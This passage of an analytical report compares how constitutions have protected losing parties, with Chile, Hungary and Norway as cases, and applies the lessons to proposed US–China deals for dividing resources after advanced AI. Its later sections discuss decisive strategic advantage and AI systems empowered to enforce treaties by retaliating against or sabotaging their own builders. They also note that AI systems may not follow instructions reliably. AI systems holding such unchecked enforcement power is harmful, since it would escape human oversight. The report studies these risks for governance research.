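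These findings are much less encouraging about the safety of protected parties than about the survival of constitutions, because a constitution can survive after an amendment removes a party's protection. In the paper's examples from the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had term limits amended so that they could run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through their legislatures, so they replaced the whole constitution. The paper counts the first three constitutions as having survived, but not the last two. In all five countries, an opposition relying on the old term limit lost that protection.

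A rough calculation can compare how well flexible and rigid constitutions protect a particular clause. Suppose that the clause is never amended in a rigid constitution but disappears if a new constitution replaces the old one. If the rigid constitution has a 13 percent chance of lasting 50 years, so does the clause. A flexible constitution has a 70 percent chance of lasting that long, so it protects the clause better only if the clause has more than about a 19 percent chance of escaping repeal by amendment. A clause that few people resent could easily meet that standard, but minorities most need protection for clauses that the majority badly wants to remove, and those probably could not.

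Some amendment rules reduce the conflict between flexibility and entrenchment. Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second-oldest still in force, and politicians have amended it in 67 different years. One parliament has to receive the proposal, and the parliament elected next has to approve it by two-thirds. This rule allowed Norway to extend the vote from property owners and civil servants in 1814 to nearly all adults by 1913, but no majority can amend the constitution without facing voters first. Under such a rule, Fidesz could not have replaced Hungary's constitution by amendment until after the 2014 election. It won two-thirds of the seats again that year, so the rule would have delayed the change without preventing it.

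Strong entrenchment may be less common than constitutional theorists assume. According to Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, most democratic constitutions are now revised often, which makes them poorly suited to entrenching their contents. Versteeg and Zackin argue that drafters instead limit officials and judges by writing detailed instructions and continually updating them. This may work well against disobedient civil servants, but it offers little protection to a party that no longer has the votes to amend the constitution.

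The United States Constitution is an obvious exception to these patterns. It has outlasted every other constitution even though it is short and hard to amend, and its drafting was exclusive even by the standards the researchers apply to other old constitutions. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was smoking at 118 and died at 122. The exception shows that none of the three features is necessary for a constitution to last, but it does not refute a tendency among hundreds of constitutions.

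### What outgoing dictators kept

Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo come closest to measuring whether constitutions protected the parties they were meant to protect. Their book *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* counts 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, the new democracy started out under a constitution that authoritarian rulers had written, and 26 of those 80 later annulled it.

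The protections did not necessarily hold in the other 54. Several of those democracies did not last long enough to annul anything. Argentina, for example, inherited an authoritarian constitution in 1973, and the army seized power again in 1976. Others amended the text until little of the original protection remained. South Africa is not on the list, although the book opens with its transition, because a country counts as democratic in the underlying data only after power has changed hands between parties.

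In the 113 transitions that Albertus and Menaldo examined in their earlier article, the last authoritarian leader was exiled, jailed or killed in 5 of the 54 cases with an inherited constitution (9 percent) and 14 of the 59 without one (24 percent). Some of these punishments happened during the transition, before the democracy was in place. The classification of cases is also open to dispute. The article puts Romania, where soldiers shot Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, among the countries without an inherited constitution, while the later book says that Romania inherited one and annulled it in 1991.

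Wealthy supporters of the old regime seem to have benefited as well. Using data from 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracies redistributed more if the outgoing elite had not written their constitution. They also found that democracy led to more redistribution only where the elite had been weak during the transition. A weak elite is less able to impose a constitution or resist taxes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of the elite's weakness.

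### Chile's long exit from the constitution of 1980

General Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship wrote Chile's 1980 constitution and held a referendum to approve it. Pinochet lost a second referendum in 1988, on whether he should rule for another eight years, and in 1989 his government agreed some changes to the constitution with the opposition. But the main protections for the outgoing regime were still there when a centre-left coalition took office in March 1990. Nine of the 47 senators were appointees. The president could not dismiss the commanders of the armed forces, and Pinochet commanded the army until 1998.

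The electoral system protected the right too. Each district elected two members, and a coalition won both seats only if it received at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. A coalition with just over a third of the vote could therefore win half the seats. In one Santiago district in the 1989 Senate election, the two centre-left candidates won about 62 percent of the vote and the two on the right about 33 percent, so each side took one seat. Ricardo Lagos, on the centre-left, lost with 31 percent, while Jaime Guzmán, the constitution's main author, won with 17 percent.

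In Chile, the centre-left won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but the appointees gave the right and its allies a majority of 25 to 22. Governments in the 1990s tried to abolish the appointed seats, and the Senate refused. This is unusually good evidence that a written protection can restrain a majority that wants to remove it, but it is not conclusive, because the army was also a threat. In May 1993, while prosecutors were looking into army payments to Pinochet's son, soldiers in combat dress gathered at army headquarters, across the road from the presidential palace.

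Congress removed the protections in stages. In 2005 it abolished the appointed seats and let the president dismiss military commanders. By then centre-left presidents had influenced some of the appointments, so the right had less to lose by giving the seats up. President Lagos, who had lost to Guzmán in 1989, signed the reform. In 2015 Congress replaced the electoral system with a more proportional one. When mass protests broke out in October 2019, most of the original political protections were gone, but critics still blamed the constitution for favouring private provision of health care, education and pensions.

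In 2020, 78 percent of Chilean voters chose to replace the constitution. They then elected a convention in which the right had only 37 of 155 seats, too few to block anything under the convention's two-thirds rule. In September 2022, 62 percent of voters rejected its draft. In a second elected body, right-wing parties held enough seats to write a text without the left, and in December 2023, 56 percent of voters rejected that draft too. Voters had many reasons for both decisions, including dissatisfaction with the government of the day. But in each body, one side could write the draft with little need for the other's consent, and then had to win approval from an electorate it did not control.

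Pinochet's constitution therefore stayed in force without most of the provisions he had included to protect his own side. In August 2022 Congress also lowered the majority needed to amend it to four-sevenths, which made the rest easier to change. Chile's 1980 constitution would count as a survivor in a study of constitutional lifespans, although its political guarantees lasted for about 15 years and its electoral system for 25.

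Pinochet was less well protected than the statistics suggest. Albertus and Menaldo count only punishments within a year of leaving office, so they classify him as a leader who escaped punishment. British police arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, and in 2000 Chile's Supreme Court removed his immunity from prosecution. His constitution did not prevent years of legal proceedings against him, though he died in 2006 without a conviction.

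### Would the protections have lasted anyway?

All these comparisons face the same objection. Protections may last mostly in countries where nobody powerful wants to break them, so the rules could reflect peaceful politics without contributing to it.

Suppose that the main parties trust each other in 50 democracies and distrust each other in another 50. Over five years, 2 percent of the trusting democracies and 12 percent of the distrustful ones break down, whatever their rules. Parties that trust each other find it easier to agree on a strong court, so 40 of the trusting democracies have one but only 10 of the distrustful ones do. Then 4 percent of democracies with strong courts would break down, compared with 10 percent of those without, so the courts would seem to cut the risk by more than half even though they had no effect.

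Selection can also hide a real benefit. Countries often reserve offices for particular groups because they expect trouble, as Lebanon did, so inclusive rules may look useless or harmful even when they are preventing something worse. The negative result for inclusive rules in peaceful countries is therefore hard to interpret.

To test whether a hidden cause explains the link between constraining rules and survival, Graham and colleagues control for income, growth, oil, ethnic divisions, past breakdowns and the level of democracy in neighbouring countries. These controls strengthened the estimated effect of constraining rules, so a hidden cause could explain the effect away only if it worked in the opposite direction from the known ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but trust between party leaders may not affect the estimate in the same direction as national income or oil. More persuasively,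 constraining rules were still associated with survival in the quarter of cases where the other factors predicted the lowest chance of survival. The association should have disappeared there if it came only from comparing countries like Denmark with fragile states.

Their instruments are, in principle, a more direct answer. They predict a country's constraining rules from its legal tradition, colonial history and early experience of centralised government, all of which predate the present balance between its parties. With these instruments, the estimated benefit of constraining rules stays about the same, and the results also support the other two findings for countries with recent or continuing civil wars.

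The weakness is that these influences may also affect democracy directly. Graham and colleagues use British colonial rule to predict inclusive, dispersive and constraining rules, which suggests that it shaped politics through more than the courts. It also left behind schools, civil services and political parties. For dispersive rules, they add mountainous terrain, on the theory that mountainous regions are hard to govern directly from a capital. But mountains also shelter rebels, and rebellion is one way democracies break down. The instruments pass the usual test of how well they predict the rules, but that test cannot show whether they affect democracy in other ways.

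Albertus and Menaldo have a similar problem. They use the strength of the state and the legislature before the transition to predict whether a dictator's constitution will outlast his rule. But a strong state could protect a former dictator without help from a constitution, for instance by keeping crowds and rival officers away from him. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* makes no comparable attempt to deal with selection, so the large effect it reports for flexible amendment rules could partly reflect the kind of country that adopts them.

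A better test would look only at protections that somebody with real power wanted to remove. Chile's appointed senators in the 1990s and South Africa's property clause in 2021 would qualify. Spain's monarchy in 1982 probably would not, since the Socialists had already accepted it. Researchers would have to record failed attempts as carefully as successful ones. They would still miss cases where politicians never tried because they expected to fail, and those may be the cases where a protection worked best.

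## What carries over to dividing resources after advanced AI

A constitutional protection matters most when somebody has the power to remove it. Some researchers expect advanced AI to give one country more of that power than any election winner has had. They propose that the leading countries agree now on how to divide future resources, while none knows which will end up ahead.

They fear that one country will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all rivals. Such a lead might come from an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress that could begin once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes what people with this view expect, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate.

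*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (O'Keefe, 2019) lists three difficulties in writing agreements that would survive such a change. The parties may not know which outcome will occur, as with a coin toss. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, as when someone rolls a hidden die with an unknown number of sides. Or they may know what is coming but have no experience of it, like someone travelling to a new country. Constitution drafters mostly face the first kind of uncertainty, since they know that somebody will win the election and roughly what governing involves.

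*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) briefly argued for a deal between the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Both should want this, because a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of everything. They would need to agree before the race is decided, because the winner would then have no reason to share.

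### The calculation for the United States and China

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Its paper *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops the argument with an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1.

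Each country values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4, 100 are worth 2, and 1 is worth 0. A country with an even chance of winning 10,000 units or being left with 1 therefore values the gamble at 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give it 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The split remains attractive even to a strong favourite. If the American chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p* to the United States, while the 5,000 units it would get from an even split are worth about 3.7. The United States should therefore accept the split unless its chance of winning exceeds about 92 percent. Likewise, China should accept unless the American chance is below about 8 percent.

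At odds more lopsided than that, the two countries could still agree on an uneven split, but the gain from agreeing shrinks:

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Forethought concludes that both countries should make a deal as early as they can. Suppose the odds are even today, and both countries expect them to be 90 to 10 in a year but can't tell which country will be ahead. Waiting would reduce the units left to bargain over from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country pulled ahead. Waiting reduces the expected number of units from any starting odds, because the loss when the odds become more lopsided outweighs the gain when they become more even. A country that is already ahead may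 still want to wait, since it expects its bargaining position to improve. Forethought answers that the other country can offer it a larger share now, drawn from the gains that delay would destroy.

The 8-to-92 range is so wide largely because the example values resources by their logarithm. If the countries valued resources by their square root, as the parties did in the earlier bargaining example, the favourite would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70 percent. A country indifferent to risk would refuse the split even at a 50 percent chance, though only just, because the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average. The example therefore assumes that both governments fear losing everything far more than they want to win everything. That is plausible for a population whose survival is at stake, but less certain for a leader who expects to win.

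Logarithmic utility also makes the deal less vulnerable to overconfidence. If each country put its own chance of winning at 75 percent, each would insist on at least 1,000 units, leaving 8,000 to bargain over. In the square-root example, two parties with the same estimates could not agree at all. Poland's communists would probably have asked for more protection in 1989 if they had feared defeat as much as the countries in Forethought's example do.

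Forethought also discusses deals between individuals. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Annie is indifferent to risk, while Bob values resources by their logarithm. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in a boom and she gives him 8 otherwise, her average rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would consider equally good rises from 31.6 to 35.5. People could make similar trades over moral questions. Someone who would care more about having resources if a certain moral theory were true would receive more if an agreed judge found it true. Courts could enforce some of these contracts, but they could not make a superpower keep its promise. Even between individuals, common law often does not recognise promises of income that nobody yet has a right to.

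### What the winner would gain by breaking the deal

The same numbers can be used to show how weak an even split would be after the race, though this extension of Forethought's example is an inference. Suppose a country holding its 5,000 units could try to seize the rest, but would fall to 1 unit if it failed. Trying is worth 4 multiplied by its chance of success, and keeping the deal is worth 3.7, so it should keep the deal unless its chance of success is above about 92 percent, the same threshold above which it would have refused to sign.

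A country with a decisive strategic advantage would almost certainly succeed if it broke the agreement, so its chance of success would be above that threshold. Even if it had signed out of caution, it would no longer have that reason to comply, because breaking the agreement would not be a risk.

A smaller promise to the loser would be easier to keep. The next table, also inferred from Forethought's numbers, compares different guarantees when the odds are even. The third column gives the sure amount that each country, before knowing who would win, would consider as good as the deal.

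| Loser receives | Winner keeps | Worth to each country beforehand | Winner's gain from breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deal) | 10,000 | 100 | none |
| 100 | 9,900 | 995 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Guaranteeing the loser 2,000 units would provide four-fifths of the value of an even split and leave the winner with much less to gain by cheating. Even a guarantee of 100 units would be worth about ten times as much as the gamble. Constitutional bargains usually guarantee losers a minimum rather than an equal share. Spain's constitution, for example, protects losing parties but does not reserve half of the government for them.

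A guarantee of any size still needs some penalty for breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them as independent states. In its formal model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. Money spent to show good intentions before the race does not help in the model, because an aggressive government would spend it too, avoid a war while it was still vulnerable, and attack later.

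### Conditions that supported the political bargains

Forethought draws comparisons with insurance, arms control and European integration. The comparisons below with Spain, South Africa and other constitutional bargains are this report's inferences, although Patell and Guest discuss several of the same conditions in relation to AI.

Uncertainty about future strength is the condition most clearly present today. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that a country could build AGI without becoming dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence at an acceptable cost. This possibility makes the future even harder to predict, but it also weakens the case for a deal. Forethought's example assumes that both governments are sure one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose instead that they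 see an 80 percent chance that neither will, and that each would then end up with 5,000 units anyway. Going without a deal would be worth about 2,290 units to each, so a deal would roughly double their prospects, compared with a fiftyfold increase in Forethought's example. That gain might not be enough to persuade a government to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

A party that leads today can accept limits that will last for decades because it expects its lead to fade. In AI, however, a small lead might grow much larger as better systems help to build their successors, according to Patell and Guest. A country that expected this would see less reason to compromise over a long period than over a short one.

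Repeated contests gave political winners a reason to obey the rules, because they expected to be in opposition again. A country with a lasting decisive strategic advantage would not expect this. Patell and Guest make the same point about reputation, which restrains a state only if others can punish it later. They add that the advantage might be temporary. The weaker country would then need protection only until it caught up, and the stronger one would have to consider how its rival would treat it afterwards.

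The losers in most of the lasting bargains could also resist, for instance by striking or by backing a coup. The smaller nuclear power might keep a similar ability if some of its missiles survived an attack. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that AI could remove the threat of retaliation, since it would have to reduce the expected damage below a disastrous level. If AI did remove that threat, the weaker side would be left with nothing to bargain with, as Czechoslovakia's communists were in November 1989.

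Resistance can also come from inside the winning country, as when most of Spain's regional commanders stayed out of the coup of 1981. A government whose weapons were run by AI might not need to persuade any commanders. Patell and Guest note that an attack using such weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and so fall outside some proposed limits on American presidents' power to start wars. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would help preserve internal resistance only if the people involved could refuse an order.

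Outside powers helped some of the bargains, though usually less than they are credited with. Europe could withhold membership from Spain and money from Hungary, but no outside power has comparable leverage over the United States or China. If either broke a deal, other countries might jointly refuse to trade with it, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need their trade.

Finally, most of the bargains that lasted had time to adjust as power shifted. An abrupt shift can lead to the kind of early attack that Powell explains. Patell and Guest cite Powell and warn that other countries might attack the United States to prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage, even at the risk of nuclear war. A deal to share resources is meant to make such an attack unnecessary, but it works only if the weaker country believes the winner will comply.

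A decisive strategic advantage would end the uncertainty, the repeated contests, the losers' power to resist and the influence of outsiders at about the same time. Political winners rarely escape so many constraints at once. Even Fidesz had to face elections, and it lost one in 2026. Patell and Guest think a promise of restraint could be credible if rivals were unsure that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would want to use it against them. If rivals were certain of all three, making the promise credible would take major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs, and even those might not be enough.

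### Enforcement without a higher authority

Forethought accepts that reputation and sanctions would not restrain a country that could take everything, and it suggests several substitutes. The least exotic is balanced growth, in which the two countries would expand in step and each would retaliate against small breaches before the other could gain a decisive lead. This would recreate the repeated contests that give politicians a reason to keep their agreements. It works only if each country can observe the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

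Arms control offers a partial precedent. Forethought points to the SALT and START treaties, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections to verify limits on nuclear arsenals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. The United States and China might similarly preserve some way of disabling each other's AI systems. But Forethought cautions that a country might be able to build up the crucial technologies in secret, leaving its rival no small breach to retaliate against.

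*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers rules built into the chips that run AI. If even a short breach of an agreement might be decisive, these rules could make the agreement more stable by preventing the breach instead of relying on other countries to respond in time. According to Patell and Guest, the technology might still take several years to develop, and a country would have to prove that it had no secret data centres.

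Countries could also give AI systems the power to enforce the deal against the country that built them. Such systems might retaliate after a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, like the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles. They might also damage their own country's assets if it cheated. Patell and Guest describe a similar mechanism that would cut power to important military data centres if the country struck first. They compare it to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

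These commitments would be stronger than any constitutional court, whose judges need the government to obey them. But each country would have to trust AI systems it could not easily inspect, and Forethought doubts that one government could verify what the other's system would do. Patell and Guest add that developers cannot yet make AI follow instructions reliably, that an enemy might fake the signal that triggers the punishment, and that a country could build new systems without the restrictions. Hungary's two-thirds majorities used a similar loophole when they obeyed the amendment rule but replaced the people and powers it was supposed to protect.

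The two countries could also build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines a joint military force controlled by AI systems that both governments have designed and checked. Any force strong enough to discipline a superpower would be worth capturing, but Forethought thinks AI might resist capture better than human commanders. A more ordinary danger is that the countries would agree to create the force but never complete it, as happened with Tunisia's constitutional court. The force would need to be working before either country gained a large lead, because the leader would then have little reason to finish it.

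The slowest approach is to merge some functions so that each country depends on the other, as European states gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies. Forethought also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Shared dependence on one economy helped keep South Africa's negotiators talking. The United States and China are becoming less dependent on each other in AI, which makes this approach less likely than it would be between close allies.

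Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods could work, though it worries that leaders would find the strongest ones too strange and untested to use. The political evidence supports less optimism about a deal signed now and enforced by technology that does not exist yet, because in Spain and South Africa, soldiers, voters, courts and rival parties were already in place when the negotiators signed.

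### Fixed shares, principles and expiry dates

If both sides can measure the resources, a fixed share lets them tell when somebody has broken the agreement. Weingast argued that clear rules help citizens resist together, and the same reasoning should apply to countries. But nobody knows which resources will matter after advanced AI, so an agreement that divides the resources valued today might leave out the most valuable ones.

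In reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary by Forethought and finm, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an alternative in which the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people or systems to interpret them later. O'Keefe similarly recommended in 2019 that parties let later decision-makers settle some of the terms, within standards agreed in advance.

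Two American cases in O'Keefe's survey show the limits of vague promises. One court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because the publishing industry had standards the court could apply. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. Countries have no established practice for dividing the resources of other planets, so a promise to share them fairly would be closer to the second case.

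South Africa's negotiators dealt with this problem by having a court interpret their principles. A resource deal could also guarantee each country a fixed minimum and leave only the rest to principles. The minimum would protect the weaker country if the interpreter favoured the winner. It could be small, since even 100 units out of 10,000 is much better than the gamble.

Forethought also considers a deal that would cover only the resources likely to be useful within about twenty years, after which the parties would negotiate again. It compares this to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after thirty years. A temporary deal is easier to sign because it limits the damage from a mistake. But at renegotiation, a country with a 90 percent chance of winning a contest could offer its rival as little as 3 units out of 10,000, and the rival should accept. Both countries would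 also have a reason to race for a stronger position as the expiry date approached, and that race could destroy the original deal.

Slovo's sunset clause favoured the side that was gaining power, and an expiry date in a deal over AI would do the same. The weaker country would lose its protection when it might need it most. O'Keefe suggests default terms that restore the original balance, for instance by making the stronger party pay heavily if renegotiation fails, but someone would still have to enforce the payment.

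### Deals made before people have had time to think

The main objection Forethought considers is that early deals would bind people before they are wise enough to make them. The objection concerns people who later see that they should never have made a bet, not those who regret it simply because they lost. The law protects children from some decisions for this reason. Adults can also make such mistakes, as they did during Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and many people, struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold their vouchers for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

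Forethought replies that waiting also has a drawback, because deals that depend on uncertainty become impossible once the uncertainty ends. It suggests reducing the danger by testing whether people understand a deal, including a clause that voids the deal if a trusted future AI finds it was badly conceived given what people knew at the time, and capping how much anyone could stake, perhaps at 10 percent of their future resources.

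This reply works better for countries sharing resources than for people selling them. A country that keeps half the resources, or even a fifth, can keep thinking about how to use them. Forethought suggests that early deals could settle only who owns resources and leave their use open. If one country takes everything, its rival loses both the resources and the chance to reflect on their use. Someone who sells a future fortune for cash today may have no way to recover it.

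Voiding clauses are riskier between countries. The winner would have the strongest motive to get the deal declared a mistake, and it might control the AI that makes the decision. Treaty law lets a state withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions, and O'Keefe reports that no state has ever successfully used this rule in court. That strictness is an advantage for a deal meant to survive an enormous change in power. Caps are safer because they limit what each side can lose without requiring anyone to judge the deal later.

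A more serious problem is that these deals would bind people who had no part in making them. Forethought says that the deals improve every party's prospects and hurt nobody else, but about four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and in the example those two countries divide all 10,000 units between them. The others might also receive nothing without a deal, but two countries enforcing a division together could be harder to resist than one. The American constitution's bargain over slavery likewise bound enslaved people, who had no say in it.

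### Slowing down instead of dividing

Some critics would use any cooperation between the United States and China to prevent the race. Michael Dickens, replying to Forethought and finm, argued that governments willing to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until people broadly agree that they know how to do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the two countries limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research, and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use.

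Another commenter, OscarD, preferred a single superintelligence built jointly by both countries. It would give weight to both countries' values, or follow a process of moral reflection they had agreed on. Forethought sees two independent powers as a source of diversity and healthy competition, but OscarD worried more about war, threats and wasteful competition. A joint system would also solve much of the enforcement problem, though OscarD accepted that governments were far from considering it.

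Slowing AI development and dividing resources could support each other. A gradual transition would give a weaker country time to adjust and inspectors time to detect cheating, restoring some of the conditions that helped political bargains survive. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a convention that combines the two. Countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft treaties, including on newly available resources on Earth and in space, before differences in national power became irreversible. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a verified agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads its power widely (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026).

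By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed on much less. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, Trump had dismissed calls to cooperate with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). CNAS recommends talks with China that include AGI, but it also advises the United States to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A government that followed both recommendations would be negotiating a deal while trying to avoid needing one.
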